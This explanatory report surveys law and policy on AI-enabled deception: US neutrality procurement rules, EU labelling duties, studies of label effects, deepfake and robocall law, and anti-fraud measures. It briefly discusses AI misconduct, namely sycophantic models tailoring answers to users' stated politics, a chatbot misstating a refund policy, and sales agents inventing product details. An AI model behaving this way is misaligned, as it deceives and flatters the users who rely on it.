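In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts.

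The order applies only to what the government buys, although companies often sell the same model to everyone. It also deals poorly with sycophancy. A model that leans left by default can shift right when a user claims to be a Republican, even if no developer planned it. A company could move the default answer to the centre and satisfy its federal customers while the model still tailored its answers to users' stated politics.

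In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general from both parties wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for tests before release, independent audits and clear warnings to users, and said that such outputs might already break state law. Their main concern was the safety of children and vulnerable adults, so they didn't ask companies to compare answers across users. The letter isn't binding, but the attorneys general can sue companies over violations of state law.

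States would probably rely on consumer protection law, which forbids businesses to mislead customers in ways that matter to them. If an audit contradicted OpenAI's assurance that personalisation doesn't change the facts ChatGPT gives, a state could argue that the company had misled its customers, without needing any law about AI.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal applied ordinary law to a misleading chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The same principle could apply to a company whose AI sales agent invents product details to win customers. But most customers won't go to a tribunal over a small purchase, such as a watch case falsely described as silicone.

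### Requiring AI systems to identify themselves

Park and colleagues also proposed "bot-or-not" laws, which would make companies clearly distinguish AI systems and their outputs from people and human work. California already had a narrow law of this kind. Since July 2019, it has banned using a bot to deceive people online about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

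The EU's transparency obligations are much broader, and most of them took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to do what.

| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | The company that provides it | Cases where it is obvious |
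| Mark AI-made media and text so that software can detect it | The company that provides the system | Minor edits, such as spelling corrections |
| Label deepfakes | The organisation that uses the system | Private individuals; lighter rules for art and satire |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest | The organisation that uses the system | Text that an editor has reviewed and takes responsibility for |

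Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the extra time didn't apply to the other duties. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The marking duty has applied to most existing systems for only a few days, so it is too early to say how well companies comply.

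In its guidelines, the European Commission expects AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, to disclose who they are acting for as well as that they are AI. If regulators applied this to a campaign's chatbot, voters would learn who was trying to persuade them, which is arguably more useful than learning that a machine wrote the message. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

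The exceptions leave large gaps. A private person can post an unlabelled deepfake on social media, and the platform that spreads it has no duty under these rules to label it, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing labels. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system applies only when they interact with it directly, so it doesn't cover a worker in a scam compound who pastes ChatGPT's reply into WhatsApp. Even if it did, the worker is already committing fraud and wouldn't comply.

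Marks that an AI company's system adds automatically are harder for a criminal to avoid than labels. But a criminal can use a model that doesn't add marks, or try to remove them. A mark in an audio file also doesn't help someone who hears the voice over the phone, unless the phone can detect the mark.

### Whether labels change what people believe

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) had almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rate news headlines. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people believe it less, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. An AI label therefore works as a mild general warning that also reduces trust in accurate AI-written text.

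Labels have even less effect on how persuasive arguments are. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policy. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale and were about equally persuasive in all three groups. Chen, Kalla and colleagues got the same result when a chatbot introduced itself as an AI. It is reasonable for people to respond this way, since a good argument is just as good if a machine wrote it.

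Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol tested whether warnings stop deepfake videos from influencing people. They showed participants deepfakes in which someone admitted to a crime or other wrongdoing. Specific warnings that the video was fake reduced its influence, but many participants still relied on it when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning, even though a fake confession is worthless as evidence.

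Labelling some AI-generated content may also make unlabelled content look more genuine. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this "implied truth effect" with fact-checkers' warnings. When some false headlines carried a warning, people became more likely to believe false headlines without one. If the same happens with AI labels, it will benefit people who never label their content, such as scammers and foreign propagandists.

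AI labels still help users recognise AI-generated content, and requiring them helps regulators because a missing label is easier to prove than an intent to deceive. But the experiments give little reason to expect a label to undo the effect of a persuasive message.

### Fake voices and the robocall rule

The United States responded to the fake Biden call by applying the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the call, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The commission also fined Steve Kramer, who had commissioned the call, and reached a $1 million settlement with Lingo Telecom, the company that had carried it.

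The settlement may matter more than the fine, because regulators can make phone companies check who is calling. These companies are few, easy to find and want to stay in business, while a scammer abroad is much harder to fine. The rule covers only voices, so it gives no protection against a chatbot that persuades voters by text. It is also legally weaker than it was in 2024, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that courts hearing lawsuits under the 1991 act don't have to follow the commission's interpretation.

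### Deepfake laws and free speech

By late 2025, more than half of US states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Most of these laws require a disclaimer, and some ban certain fakes shortly before a vote. California's went furthest, with one 2024 law that let people sue over materially deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to block or label it.

Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a fake Kamala Harris voice, challenged both laws. Judge John Mendez wrote in October 2024 that the first law acted as "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck it down for violating the right to free speech. He rejected the platform law because a federal statute protects websites from liability for what their users post.

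One argument against such laws is that American courts protect many false statements. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law that criminalized lying about having won a military medal, partly because other people could expose such lies. Another argument is that if the state could punish false political speech in general, officials with a stake in the answer would decide what counted as false. Satire is at particular risk. California exempted parody that carried a disclaimer, but the required text was so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Candidates can also already sue for defamation.

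Supporters of the laws reply that exposing a lie takes time. A candidate can answer a fake speech released months before an election but has little time to answer one released the night before, and a defamation case may take years. They also argue that a deepfake differs from a false claim about someone because it imitates direct evidence, so viewers think they are judging the candidate's own words and see no reason to check.

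Courts can be slow to decide whether laws against election deepfakes are constitutional. Minnesota, for example, makes some deepfakes a crime in the run-up to an election. In January 2025 a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly for procedural reasons, without deciding whether it was constitutional. She also threw out testimony from the state's expert on misinformation, because he had used GPT-4o to help draft it and it cited articles that didn't exist. The social network X filed its own challenge to the law that April.

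The objections are strongest against broad bans on deceptive content about candidates. A ban on false voting instructions would be much easier to defend, because the correct date is a matter of record and nobody needs to lie about it to make a political point. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. Such a law would have covered the New Hampshire call, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives a wrong deadline by mistake.

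Disclaimer rules are easier to defend than bans, but they seem to have had limited effect in the 2026 midterms. More than 70% of the AI-made campaign videos that researchers found had no disclaimer. Some of those videos came from states that don't require one, so the figure doesn't show how many campaigns broke the law. Television stations can't do much about missing disclaimers, because federal law forbids them to censor candidates' own ads.

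### Political advertising in the EU

The EU regulates who pays for a political message and how it reaches people, which avoids some disputes about whether the message is true. Since 10 October 2025, every political ad has had to name its sponsor and the election it concerns. Online advertisers can target people only with data those people provided and explicitly agreed to share for political ads. They can't profile people using sensitive information such as religion or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU can't buy political ads in the three months before an election.

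These rules would make it harder to send contradictory promises to tenants and landlords, but only if the promises were ads. The law defines political advertising to include messages that a party produces itself, so it may also cover a party's chatbot. It seems unlikely to cover a general-purpose chatbot that gives slanted answers when no one has paid for the slant.

The rules also led Google and Meta to stop selling political ads in the EU, with both saying the requirements were unworkable. This removes one way to spread deepfakes, but campaigns can still post them for free. It also means the companies add fewer new entries to their public ad archives.

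### Checks that don't depend on spotting the fake

People recognise AI voices not much better than chance, so the most useful defences against fraud work even when the fake is perfect. The simplest is to call back. If a supposed boss asks for an urgent transfer, the employee hangs up and rings the boss's number already on file, because the scammer usually doesn't control that phone.

A check on a payment request has to take place outside the conversation that the scammer arranged. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong became suspicious of an email about a secret transaction. He was reassured when he joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and he sent about $25 million. A call to the real finance department would probably have stopped the first payment. Such calls do little against romance-baiting, though, because the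 victim never knew a real person to call.

For phishing, Czybik and colleagues recommend publishing less information that can be linked to an email address, training people to recognise personalised messages, and adding technical safeguards for when someone clicks anyway. Publishing less could remove part of the attacker's advantage, but their results suggest that this isn't enough, because people with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often. An organisation would need to prevent addresses from being linked to personal information at all, for example by replacing public addresses with contact forms, which would also make its staff harder for honest strangers to reach.

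The evidence that training employees to recognise phishing works is weak. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) followed about 19,500 employees of a hospital system in San Diego through eight months of simulated phishing. Trained employees failed only about 2 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The training wasn't designed for AI-personalised emails, but there is no obvious reason it would work better against more convincing ones.

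Technical safeguards look more effective. A security key or passkey proves a person's identity only to the real website, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. The company reported this itself, without a control group, but the mechanism is sound. It works equally well however persuasive the email is, though it doesn't help if the victim willingly sends money.

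### Delaying payments and refunding victims

Banks can still intervene at that last step. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the bank time to call the customer and the customer time to talk to a friend. Once the money has been sent, quick reporting improves the chance of freezing it. In 2024, the FBI tried to stop about $848 million in fraudulent transfers and froze 66% of it. Victims had reported these cases quickly, so the rate for fraud in general would be far lower.

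Banks can't simply delay everything that looks odd, because scams are rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is a scam, and an AI system catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it would flag 95 of the 100 scams and 999 honest payments. The chance that a flagged payment is really a scam is:

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

Ten out of eleven delayed customers would have done nothing unusual. The bank can reasonably ask them all a question, but not block them all for three days.

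AI can also look for scams earlier. In the phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of phishing emails and raised few false alarms. Such a filter has the same problem with rare events, and there are few signs of fraud for it to detect in the early weeks of romance-baiting, when the messages are merely friendly.

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has also required banks to refund most people whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank can deduct an excess of up to £100. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half of the refund. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

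The refunds work well. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible cases during the new rule's first nine months. Under the earlier voluntary system, banks returned 62% of losses in 2023, though that figure includes cases the new rule doesn't cover.

It is less clear whether the rule prevents fraud. In theory it should, because the receiving bank now loses money when it lets criminals open accounts. But according to the industry body UK Finance, losses to these scams were £460 million in 2023 and £451 million in 2024, and in the first half of 2025 they were 12% higher than a year earlier. Losses might have grown faster without the rule, but there is no comparable group of exempt banks to test this against. Critics had also warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless, and these totals can't show whether that happened.

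The rule doesn't cover most romance-baiting. Victims often move money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and send it on from there. The first payment isn't eligible because it goes to an account the victim controls, and the second isn't eligible because it isn't a bank transfer.

### Making platforms share the cost

Many scams begin with an ad or message on a social network, which usually loses nothing when a user is cheated. Reuters reported in November 2025 that internal Meta documents projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. The documents showed that Meta banned advertisers only if its systems calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud, and charged suspected scammers below that threshold more for ads. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and too broad.

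Some governments are trying to change this incentive. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that lets the government require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and report scams, with fines of about A$50 million. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that platforms should compensate banks for refunds to victims if the platform knew about fraudulent content and didn't remove it. Both approaches cover scams whether or not the scammer used AI, which is an advantage because victims and investigators often can't tell.

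### Which measures reach which deception

| Source of the false belief | Measures that can reach it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to steal | Call-backs, security keys, payment delays, refunds | Romance-baiting paid in cryptocurrency |
| A campaign or foreign state uses AI on voters | Robocall rule, deepfake laws, EU advertising rules | Private text conversations with hidden sponsors |
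| A system misleads people to reach a goal | EU ban if serious harm follows, consumer law | Many small falsehoods that nobody finds worth a lawsuit |
| A system tells users what they want to hear | EU ban if serious harm follows, consumer and data protection law | Slanted answers that harm no individual user |
| A chatbot makes an honest mistake about voting | Few specific rules | Voters who miss a deadline |

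Defences against fraud are the most developed, partly because a stolen sum is easy to prove and someone can be made to refund it. A slanted answer usually leaves no such sum to prove or refund, and legal action mostly begins only when a harmed person complains.

Regulators could close part of that gap by requiring large chatbot companies to let independent researchers run cross-user audits on the finished product. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule that lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including risks to elections, but it covers a chatbot only if the service falls into one of those categories. Researchers would also need permission to run many repeated tests with realistic accounts, because real users' stored conversations are private and rarely contain the same question twice.
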